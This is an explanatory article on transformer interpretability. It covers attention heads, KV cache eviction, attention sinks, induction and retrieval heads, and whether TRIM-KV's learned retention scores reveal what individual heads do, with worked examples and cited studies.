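# The roles of attention layers and heads in language models, and whether learned importance scores reveal them

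## How attention heads work and what it means for one to have a role

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use attention layers to copy information from earlier words to later ones. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and a single model can have more than a thousand heads. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have assigned roles to many of them. Some heads copy names, some attend to the previous word, and many seem to do nothing most of the time. To save memory, engineers now also train small add-on networks that score how long each head should keep each token in memory. *Cache What Lasts* (Bui, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposed using these retention scores to interpret the model. Whether this works depends on what a head computes and what it means for a head to have a role.

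### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of blocks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes each block as an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. Only the attention layers carry information between positions in the text.

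Both kinds of layer read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel that lets any later layer read what an earlier one added. The output of an attention layer is exactly the sum of the outputs of its heads, so a researcher can isolate what one head adds, or delete it and see what changes.

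The vector at each position soon holds information about more than its own word. Halfway through the layers, the vector at "bank" may already include information that earlier layers copied from "river", and the vector at a full stop may include a good deal about the sentence before it. A later head that copies from the full stop may therefore get mostly information about that sentence, and little about the punctuation mark itself.

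### One head, step by step

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, which training has fixed, and so produces a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label on a token, and the value is the content behind the label. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, and the softmax function turns the results into shares:

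$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q$ is the current query, $k_i$ is the key of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. The number inside the exponential is the logit, a raw score for how well the key matches the query. The result $a_i$ is the attention weight, a share between 0 and 1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights,

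$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

and a last matrix converts $o$ into the form in which the head adds it to the residual stream.

Suppose a model is processing the text "scared winged creature", shortened from an example by Beckmann and Queloz, with one token per word. It has reached "creature", and one of its heads tends to fetch adjectives. If that head's logits are 4 for "scared", 1 for "winged" and 0 for "creature" itself, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which total 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which sum to 1.01 because of rounding. The three-point difference between the logits for "scared" and "winged" makes the weight on "scared" about 20 times the weight on "winged".

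If we subtract 10 from every logit, giving −6, −9 and −10, nothing in the text matches well, but the weights stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and its weights always sum to one, even when nothing is relevant. A weight of 0.94 therefore means that a token matched better than the alternatives, though every token may have matched poorly.

The values matter just as much. If the value vector of "scared" has length 0.1 and that of "winged" has length 20, then "scared" contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "winged" contributes one of length 0.93, which is about ten times as long even though "winged" gets only about a twentieth as much attention.

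### The key-value cache and eviction

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step every head needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes as

$$2 \times B \times T \times L \times H \times d \times s$$

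for $B$ texts in parallel, $T$ tokens in each, $L$ layers, $H$ sets of keys and values per layer, vectors of $d$ numbers and $s$ bytes per number; the 2 covers keys and values. Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers, has 8 sets per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number that makes 131,072 bytes for every token, or a little over 4 gigabytes for one text that fills its window of 32,768 tokens. The cache grows in a straight line with the text. (Some newer models mix in layers that compress the past into a state of fixed size. Those layers keep no separate entry per token, so the question of which tokens a head keeps does not arise for them.)

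Each layer of Mistral-7B has 32 heads that compute their own queries, but only 8 sets of keys and values. Each set, called a KV head, is shared by four query heads. Without this sharing, the model would need four times as much memory to store keys and values. *GQA* (2023) introduced this design as grouped-query attention, and *PeekKV* (2026) notes that most open-weight models now use it, including Llama 3 and Qwen.

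Sharing slows the growth of the cache but doesn't stop it. Eviction goes further by permanently deleting a token's key and value from one head's cache. Bui and colleagues represent this with a binary variable on each token's term in the softmax, which is 1 while the token is in the cache and 0 after it is evicted. A fixed budget limits how many tokens can be kept at once. Each KV head has its own cache, so one head can drop a token that another keeps, and researchers may try to interpret the pattern of which tokens each head keeps.

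Grouped-query attention limits that interpretation. According to *PeekKV*, deleting an entry frees memory only when it is deleted for every query head in the group, so the choice has to be made for the group as a whole. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) scores tokens by the attention that later tokens will give them, averages over the query heads in a group, and describes the result as their combined demand. Suppose one query head uses a name from 10,000 tokens back while the other three in its group use only the last dozen words. Their shared cache has to hold both, and a score for the KV head describes none of the four. In Mistral-7B, such scores would give 256 profiles for 1,024 query heads.

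### Sinks, windows and summaries

Three patterns recur in descriptions of what heads attend to or keep. The best known is the attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of what the text says. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Sinks are usually among the first few tokens, and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement of almost 80% of attention going to the start-of-text token in Llama-3 405B. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but supplies little information. On the common reading, a head has to put its attention somewhere, so it puts it where it does no harm. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) describes the sink as the token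 a head falls back on when it has no result to return.

Evicting a sink nonetheless ruins a model's predictions. Xiao and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, where higher perplexity means worse text prediction. When they limited the model to the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. The worked example helps explain why. Deleting the token with logit 4 raises the weights on the other two from 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.73 and 0.27. If the deleted token was a sink, a head that had been adding next to nothing now adds irrelevant content at close to full strength. So a cache may need to keep a token that carries no content at all, which makes it hard to treat a token's importance as a measure of its meaning.

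A head has a local window when it uses only the most recent tokens. The phrase also describes the engineering choice that failed in the Llama-2 test, in which the software gives every head the same window and deletes the tokens outside it. When applied to a single head, the term describes only the positions the head uses. Nearby tokens can hold information that earlier layers brought from far away, so a head with a window of ten tokens may still handle content from the opening paragraph.

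The third pattern is the summary token, a token such as a full stop whose stored state is thought to carry the content of the text before it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found signs of this when a model judges sentiment. Changing the stored states at two commas alone disturbed the answer about as much as changing the phrases before them. Training can also force the pattern. In *SepLLM* (2024), each token can attend only to the initial tokens, the separators and its own neighbours, so older content reaches it mainly through the separators. It is less clear how much ordinary models do this without such a restriction, since *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) got different results for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma.

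Tokens that summarise a sentence are easy to confuse with attention sinks. Su and colleagues list strong delimiters among the tokens that serve as sinks in language models, and a full stop is a delimiter. A head that keeps only full stops could be storing summaries of sentences, or it could be placing attention on tokens whose content it doesn't use.

### Three meanings of "role"

A head's "role" can mean which tokens it gives attention weight to. It can also mean what information the head moves, which depends on the values and the output matrix, or how the model's behavior depends on the head, which shows only when the head is removed or altered. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which can mislead them because evidence for one doesn't establish another.

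Elhage and colleagues show that an attention head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it reads from, while its value and output matrices determine what it takes from those tokens and writes onward. One can therefore hold a head's attention weights fixed and still change all the information it moves by changing the value and output matrices.

Wang (2026) did something close to that in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, using three small Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth. Among the heads sensitive to the labels, Wang found writers, which push the model toward the right answer, and cancellers, which push it toward the wrong one. Writers gave 34–52% of their attention to the example labels. Cancellers gave 9 to 17 percentage points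 less to the labels, and more to the comma and space used as formatting. In 20 of 27 cases, most of a canceller's effect still came from the examples and the query, although an attention map might suggest that it was half idle. For one canceller, Wang shuffled the values among positions while holding the attention weights fixed, which removed 82% of its push toward the wrong answer on one task and 52% on another.

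*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports a similar gap in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Heads that supported the model's choice and heads that opposed it concentrated their attention on the relevant lines of the prompt almost equally. This comparison is descriptive, since the study did not alter the attention, but it agrees with Wang's intervention in that selective attention identifies heads that matter but not the direction of their effect.

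A head can also be necessary without writing the answer into the model's prediction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images whose colors contradict common knowledge. A few heads in late layers wrote the color into the prediction. Most of the other heads that the study had identified as causally important almost never did, but the models still needed them because they steered information that later heads used. Heads that attend to the previous token are a simpler case. Their attention maps show only this local pattern, but the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied relied on such a head to continue a repeated sequence.

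Removing heads can also hide what they do, because some heads cancel out the effects of others. When Wang zeroed the cancellers' output, accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one of the tasks, removing the writers lowered support for the right answer by 0.25 nats (a unit of log-probability), removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. Someone who removed only the whole group would have concluded that it did nothing. Cancellation can mislead in this way whatever the size of the effects, which may differ in bigger models. The smallest model also labelled only 54.6% of the pairs correctly before any heads were removed, barely better than chance.

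A head's role can also change with the task. One group of Wang's cancellers supported the right answer when the prompt asked for antonyms instead. Beckmann and Queloz add that a single head can carry out several operations at once, because its matrices act on many features of the text. "The role of head 4 in layer 11" usually means the head's role in some kind of text, as judged by some measure.

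Bui and colleagues describe "functional roles" for KV heads based on which tokens each one keeps. Some keep recent tokens, others keep numbers and operators, and a few keep full stops. The tokens a head keeps are most closely related to where it attends, since it can attend only to tokens still in its cache. The scores may reveal more than that, because training penalizes scores that make the model's output drift from the original, which ties them at least loosely to behavior. But each score covers several query heads at once, and a high score on a full stop could mean that the token is an attention sink or that it holds a summary of earlier text. The central question is whether a score for each layer or head can show what information a head moves and what the model needs it for, or only where it attends.

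## Reading roles from attention maps

The oldest way to assign a role to a head is to look at which tokens it attends to. An attention map is a table of one head's attention weights on one text. It has a row for each current token and a column for each token the head can read, and $A_{t,s}$ is the weight from the token at position $t$ to the token at position $s$. In the "scared winged creature" example, the row for "creature" is 0.94, 0.05, 0.02.

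A model with a thousand heads produces a thousand maps for every text, so researchers rarely judge them by eye. They pick a pattern, average how much of each head's attention fits it, and name the highest-scoring heads after the pattern. The labels therefore depend on the patterns, texts and cut-offs the researchers choose.

### Scores for distance and repetition

The simplest pattern is attention to the token just before the current one. For a text of $T$ tokens, a head's previous-token score is

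$$S_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} A_{t,\,t-1}$$

A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, used a broader measure, the average distance over which a head attends:

$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\,\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

Here $R$ is the set of positions in the model's answer. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by this distance on school math problems, and treated the heads with the shortest distances as local and those with the longest as global.

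Attention sinks can distort such a ranking. Suppose that at position 2,001, a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token, which acts as a sink, and 40% to the previous token. Its average attention distance is about 1,200 tokens, so it would count as global, although it uses content only from the previous token.

Induction heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier and "A" comes up again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined these heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, where phrases remembered from training are no help. For $n$ different random tokens, repeated once, the induction score is the average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one:

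$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=n+1}^{2n} A_{t,\,t-n+1}$$

The example sequence is "lamp fox nine tree lamp fox nine tree", so $n = 4$. The weights below are invented but typical of a strong induction head.

| Current token | Earlier copy | Token that followed it | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (position 5) | position 1 | fox (position 2) | 0.90 |
| fox (position 6) | position 2 | nine (position 3) | 0.85 |
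| nine (position 7) | position 3 | tree (position 4) | 0.80 |
| tree (position 8) | position 4 | lamp (position 5) | 0.65 |

The average is 0.80. Olsson and colleagues use two heads in different layers to explain how the model can attend from "lamp" to "fox", an unrelated word. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about "lamp" into the vector at "fox". When the model reaches the second "lamp", the induction head's query matches the key at "fox", because that key carries the information that "lamp" came before it. The induction head then makes "fox" a more likely prediction. This mechanism needs at least two layers, and the researchers had found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

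The score covers only half of the definition of an induction head. The head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to, which an attention map cannot show. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) did not test for this, on the grounds that a high attention score is specific enough to identify induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

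A near-perfect score doesn't show that a model relies on the head to copy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured eight small open models. The best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The paper then zeroed the top head in each model and measured how much worse copying became, and did the same for each of 24 random heads. Zeroing the top head did clearly more damage in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M and somewhat more in Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, removing the multi-layer perceptron in the same layer did more harm than removing the head.

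Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, which they defined as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They rated their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

### How researchers found retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch a fact from far back in a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which an experimenter hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated document and asks the model about it. One needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

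While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a needle token if two things hold at the same step. The token must receive more of the head's attention than any other, and it must be the very token that the model is writing. If $N$ is the set of needle tokens and $G$ the set of tokens for which the head earned credit, the retrieval score is

$$S_{\text{ret}} = \frac{|G \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over roughly 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles placed at ten depths, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. In every model they tested, across four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. A base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of versions that others had trained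 further, so further training seems to leave these heads largely in place.

This score is stricter than the induction score because it ties attention to the model's output. It is still a correlation, since a head can attend to "sandwich" when the model writes "sandwich" without causing that output. To test causation, Wu and colleagues also disabled heads. Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100, while disabling random other heads did much less damage. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual attention sink.

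Another limitation of the score is that it counts only verbatim copying, so a head that retrieves "sandwich" when the model writes "lunch" does not raise its score. Researchers still use the definition despite this, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) starts from it.

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RazorAttention*, showed that scores from meaningless text can predict which heads need a full cache on real questions. They fed models about 2,500 random tokens repeated four times, then selected the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% that attended most to earlier copies of the current token. On a test of questions about long documents, a model scored 46.9% with its full cache and 40.8% when every head kept only the latest 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache for the selected heads raised the score to 45.5%, while restoring it for randomly chosen heads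 gave 40.7%. The attention pattern therefore identified a group of heads that the model needs for distant text, though the test reveals little about any single head in the group. Other researchers have since trained gates to find a similar split between heads.

### From BERT to a census of Mistral-7B

Much of this approach goes back to BERT, a late-2010s model that fills in hidden words and, unlike today's text generators, reads in both directions. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and averaged each of its 144 heads' attention maps across them. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage.

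They also tested heads for grammar. For each word, they treated the word that received the most attention as the head's guess at a grammatical partner, and compared the guesses with a hand-annotated corpus. One head matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, though, the best head reached 70.4% and the fixed rule 70.2%, so a head could score about 70% by attending to the next word, without tracking grammar. Reading a role from attention therefore requires a baseline of this kind. Retention scores need one too, because a head that keeps recent tokens will keep many related words by accident.

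Separators were an early case of the question of whether tokens act as sinks or summaries. Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to the separator when its own function doesn't apply. They doubted that separators collected information about a whole passage for other heads to read, because heads processing a separator gave over 90% of their attention to separators and so could hardly have been gathering the passage's content.

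BERT is small and old, and its passages had at most 128 tokens. In November 2026, Oskin did a much larger count, covering all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. He took 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels, which gave 102,400 current tokens, and sorted each head's attention by where it landed. Sinks received 59.8% of it. The table shows how the rest divides, and the last column converts each figure into a share of all attention.

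| Where attention goes | Share of non-sink attention | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| The previous token | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Tokens 2 to 8 back | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Tokens 9 to 64 back | 19.1% | 7.7% |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% | 1.4% |
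| Earlier copies of the current token, or the token before them | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% | 2.3% |

The share of attention attributed to sinks depends on a broad definition. Oskin counted as sinks the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions of the window, every newline, and any token that received more than 5% of the window's attention. A newline that summarised a paragraph would therefore count as a sink, as would a word that many heads attended to for its meaning, so we can't use the census to measure how much attention goes to summary tokens.

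Oskin found that few heads specialise, which makes them hard to name. Judged by the share of non-sink attention that went to its top category, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head gave its top category only 23%. The previous token was the top category for 214 heads, but calling them all "previous-token heads" would leave out most of what a typical one attends to. When Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local heads, so coarse labels such as "local" fit many more heads than fine ones do.

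Induction looks rare here partly because novels seldom repeat text as exactly as the random-token test does. Oskin compared the attention a token received with the head's average for tokens at the same distance. Tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token got 1.7 times the average. The ratio was 3.8 when the two latest tokens both matched the earlier text, and 4.6 when three or more did. In a repeated random sequence, the match grows with each token, so a high induction score shows what a head does under ideal conditions and is weaker evidence of what it usually does on ordinary text.

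The census also tested whether attention predicts the model's next word. Oskin selected 16 heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token and used them to build a rule that finds the copy they attend to and guesses the word that followed it. Adding the rule to a simple word-based predictor raised agreement with Mistral-7B by about 1.6 percentage points on held-out text. Always using the latest copy added only 0.6 to 0.7 points, so choosing a copy by these heads' attention works better than choosing the latest one. Similar rules built from the heads that attend most to the previous token added almost nothing. Those heads still contribute indirectly, because an induction head depends on one. Oskin removed no heads in this part of the work, so the results describe the heads' behavior but don't show which heads the model needs.

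Counts of local heads can look inconsistent with Oskin's census. In *RedKnot*, a system for reusing stored keys and values, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran needle tests and classed 83.4% to 96.8% of KV heads as local. They give this range for three models but list five beside it, and elsewhere they put the share at 85% to 88%. In the census, by contrast, distant content words were the favorite category of 490 of the 1,024 heads, nearly half.

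The two studies measured different things. The census counted tokens as distant if they were at least 65 tokens away, which a local window of a few hundred tokens would still cover. Liu and colleagues classed a head as local if its stored keys and values barely changed when different text came before them. Many heads may give some attention to distant tokens that could be removed with little harm, and an attention map alone cannot distinguish those heads from the ones that depend on distant tokens.

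### Does attention explain what a model does?

In 2019 researchers began to argue over whether attention weights explain a model's behavior. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. A single attention layer on top weighted the words before the network classified the text or answered a question. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different answers.

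"Attention is not Explanation" found that attention weights did not reliably agree with another measure of word importance, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the output. The paper compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would change the output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.37 for movie reviews and around 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. The paper also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the answer almost the same. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", yet the network was equally sure that the review was negative. An exception was spotting diabetes in hospital notes,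 where a few words probably gave the answer away and moving attention off them did change the result.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted attention weights instead. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classification changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Across four datasets, neither deletion changed the classification in 84% to 90% of cases. They then deleted weights one after another until the classification changed. Starting with the largest weights usually took fewer deletions than a random order, but ordering the weights by gradient often took even fewer.

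Both pairs of researchers traced much of the problem to the layers below the attention layer. Recurrent layers mix information between words, so a weight on "waste" is a weight on a vector that also describes its neighbors. Attention did much better without this mixing. In Jain and Wallace's simplest networks, its agreement with gradients on movie reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65, and in Serrano and Smith's, attention became roughly as good a guide as gradients.

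Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked substitute weights separately for each text, without using the network that normally computes them. Nobody had shown that a working model would produce such weights. They added that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They backed this up with experiments. First, they forced the networks to weigh all words equally. On two news-sorting tasks, this lowered performance by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so those tasks couldn't be used to judge attention. Then they copied the trained weights into a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.75 with the copied ones. The copied weights evidently carried information about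 which words matter.

In their last experiment, however, they successfully trained complete models to give the same answers as the originals while attending to different words. On three of the four datasets, the simpler network scored much lower with the new weights than with the original ones (0.50 on diabetes), but the models that produced the new weights performed as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can plausibly explain a decision without being the one faithful account of how the model reached it.

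These findings probably apply only in part to current language models. The experiments used one attention layer and a handful of possible answers, and Serrano and Smith noted that they had not tested models with many heads. Weights in current models probably can't be shuffled with so little effect on predictions. When Xiao and colleagues dropped four early tokens from Llama-2-13B's cache, which shifted the weights in every head, its predictions collapsed. Mixing is still a problem, and likely a worse one, because a head in layer 20 receives vectors that 19 earlier layers have already mixed.

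The question has also shifted from which input words matter to what individual heads do, and a head's attention is by definition part of what it does. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that anyone who only wants to rank input words by importance can use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients. Attention can also help locate influential places in a text. Li and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B to write other likely tokens at chosen points in its answers to 70 math problems. In 87% of trials, the rest of the answer changed more when the altered token had received heavy attention from global heads. That shows the tokens mattered, though their influence may have travelled through other heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to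 test by intervening on the heads, and the evidence supports that position.

### Weighting attention by the size of the values

One flaw in attention maps has a simple partial remedy. As the earlier example of "scared" and "winged" showed, a large weight on a short value vector moves almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure the length of the vector that each token actually contributes:

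$$c_{t,s} = \lVert A_{t,s}\, v_s W_O \rVert$$

Here $v_s$ is the value vector of token $s$, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix.

They applied the measure to BERT, using the same kind of Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. Separators, commas and full stops received large weights but contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and full stops, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the view that BERT's heads attend to separators when the heads have nothing to add. The correlation is much weaker for punctuation, so some full stops may carry content.

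The arithmetic holds for any transformer, so the correction still applies to current models. It also gives a separate result for each query head, even when several query heads share a KV head and therefore a single retention score.

The length of a head's contribution still doesn't measure its direction. Two long contributions can cancel out, and Wang's cancelling heads would score as highly as heads that push toward the right answer. Length also doesn't show whether any later layer uses what the head adds.

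Maps are also very large at the lengths where caches become a problem. For a text of 32,768 tokens, each head's map has about 537 million entries, and the maps for all of Mistral-7B have about 550 billion. Fast attention software avoids storing the maps, and Tang and colleagues give this as a reason not to base eviction on attention weights. One retention score per token for each KV head would be 8.4 million numbers for the same text.

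## Reading roles from learned retention scores

An attention weight describes a single step in the model's processing, but managing a cache requires predicting whether any later token will need an entry. In TRIM-KV, Bui and colleagues train small gates to make this prediction. Each gate scores a token once, when the token enters the cache, so later text cannot affect the score. Three papers from 2026 describe similar gates trained on different signals, and the roles they report differ partly because of the training.

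### From a token to a score

TRIM-KV adds one gate to each layer of a model whose own weights stay fixed. The gate is a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units. It reads the vector $x_i$ that enters the attention layer at token $i$ and outputs one number for each KV head:

$$\beta_i = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) + b)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the result to a retention score $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, and $b$ is a learned offset. The vector $x_i$ contains information that earlier layers copied from other tokens, so the same word can get different scores in different sentences.

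During training, the gate weakens each token's part in attention as the token ages. At position $t$, token $i$ has age $t-i$, and its attention weight becomes

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\beta_i^{\,t-i}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j}\beta_j^{\,t-j}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}$$

if we leave out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. A score of 1 leaves attention as it was. A lower score shrinks the token's term by the same factor with every new token, which amounts to adding $(t-i)\ln\beta_i$ to its logit. At an age of 200, a score of 0.999 takes 0.2 off the logit, while a score of 0.9 takes off 21 and in practice removes the token.

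Real eviction either keeps a token or removes it. Bui and colleagues use gradual decay instead because training has to measure how a small change in a score affects the output, which a switch between 0 and 1 doesn't allow. The drawback is that a token's importance can only fall with age. If a token goes unused for 5,000 steps and then becomes relevant, it will still be available only if its score was high enough to last through the whole gap.

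### What the training rewards

Three losses shape the scores. The distillation loss grows when the gated model's predictions differ from those of the original model. The next-token loss grows when the gated model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. Neither gives the gate much reason to forget. That pressure comes from the capacity loss, which Bui and colleagues compute for each KV head:

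$$L_{\text{cap}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta_i^{\,t-i} - M\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text and $M$ is the number of slots, which was 256 in the main experiments. In the inner sum, a token whose weight has decayed to 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a slot. The gate is penalized only when this sum exceeds $M$.

Suppose a gate gave every token in a head the same score. In a long text the sum would approach $1/(1-\beta)$, so any score above about 0.9961 would push it past the limit of 256. At that score a token's weight halves every 177 tokens. To score some tokens at 0.9999, the gate has to score most of the others well below 0.9961. A low score on a comma therefore means that the space was better used for other tokens, though the comma may still have been useful to the head.

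The capacity loss also contributes most to the ranking's usefulness. Bui and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on AIME24, a set of competition math problems from 2024, with room for 4,096 tokens per head. The model solved 75.8% of the problems when the gates were trained with all three losses. This fell to 72.1% without distillation, 72.5% without the next-token loss, and 42.9% without the capacity loss. The gates start with scores of almost exactly 1, and without pressure to save space, little in training pushes the scores apart. Distillation had a small effect even though it is the loss that ties the gates to the original model's predictions.

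### An eviction, step by step

After training, attention returns to its normal form and the gates only determine which tokens to delete. When a head's cache exceeds its budget, the software deletes the token with the lowest current score, $\beta_i^{\,t-i}$. Here is an invented cache with three tokens and room for two.

| Token | Retention score | Age in tokens | Current score | Tokens until the score halves |
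|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.9999 | 1,000 | 0.905 | 6,931 |
| Digit | 0.999 | 200 | 0.819 | 693 |
| Comma | 0.9 | 5 | 0.590 | 6.6 |

The comma is evicted first, although it is by far the youngest. Every token enters the cache with a current score of 1, which protected the comma briefly. When the comma was one token old, its score was 0.9, above the digit's 0.822. One token later, it had fallen to 0.81, just below the digit's 0.821.

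The same arithmetic can produce a local window. If the gate gives every token in a head the same retention score, the oldest token always has the lowest current score, so the head keeps exactly the latest $M$ tokens. Suppose instead that words score 0.99 and numbers score 0.999, so that numbers last ten times as long. If the text alternates between words and numbers, a head with 256 slots will have one window for words, covering about the last 46 positions, and another for numbers, covering about the last 466.

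The gates often predict a token's usefulness well. On questions about chat histories of up to 123,000 tokens, a version of Qwen3-4B scored 49.4% with its full cache and 44.8% when TRIM-KV kept about a quarter of it. Keeping only the first and most recent tokens within the same budget gave about 28%. But on a test that asks for one entry from a long list of arbitrary keys and values, the full cache gave 66%, while TRIM-KV with room for 4,096 tokens gave 0%. The gate had to score each entry before the question arrived, and an arbitrary entry contains no sign that it will be needed. A retention score measures a token's expected usefulness based on the gate's training texts, which can differ greatly from its usefulness in the current text.

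### What the heads of Qwen3-4B keep

Bui and colleagues looked for roles in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers with 8 KV heads each, or 288 in all. Every plot comes from one run, in which the model solved the first AIME24 problem, about a morning walk with a stop at a coffee shop. They plotted the scores and evictions of heads across the model. For seven heads, they also printed the text and marked which tokens remained in a 256-token cache when the answer was complete. The table lists the heads they describe, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

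| KV head | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 0 | Several windows of different lengths |
| Layer 1, head 1 | The most recent tokens |
| Layer 4, head 5 | Pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and fillers such as "wait" and "let" |
| Layer 6, head 4 | The most recent tokens |
| Layer 9, head 7 | Words from the problem statement |
| Layer 15, head 2 | Certain high-scoring tokens, with no window |
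| Layer 15, head 5 | The most recent tokens |
| Layer 20, head 5, and layer 30, head 4 | Instructions and the problem statement, plus recent tokens |
| Layer 27, head 2 | Mostly full stops |
| Layer 32, head 2 | Numbers and mathematical operators |
| Layer 35, head 1 | Text that prompts the model to reason, plus recent tokens |

Windows were more common in early layers and attention sinks in later ones. There were exceptions, such as the head in layer 15 that keeps recent tokens. In layer 1, head 1, nearly all tokens had the same score, which produces a plain window. The several windows in layer 0 fit the example of words and numbers, in which groups of tokens fade at different rates.

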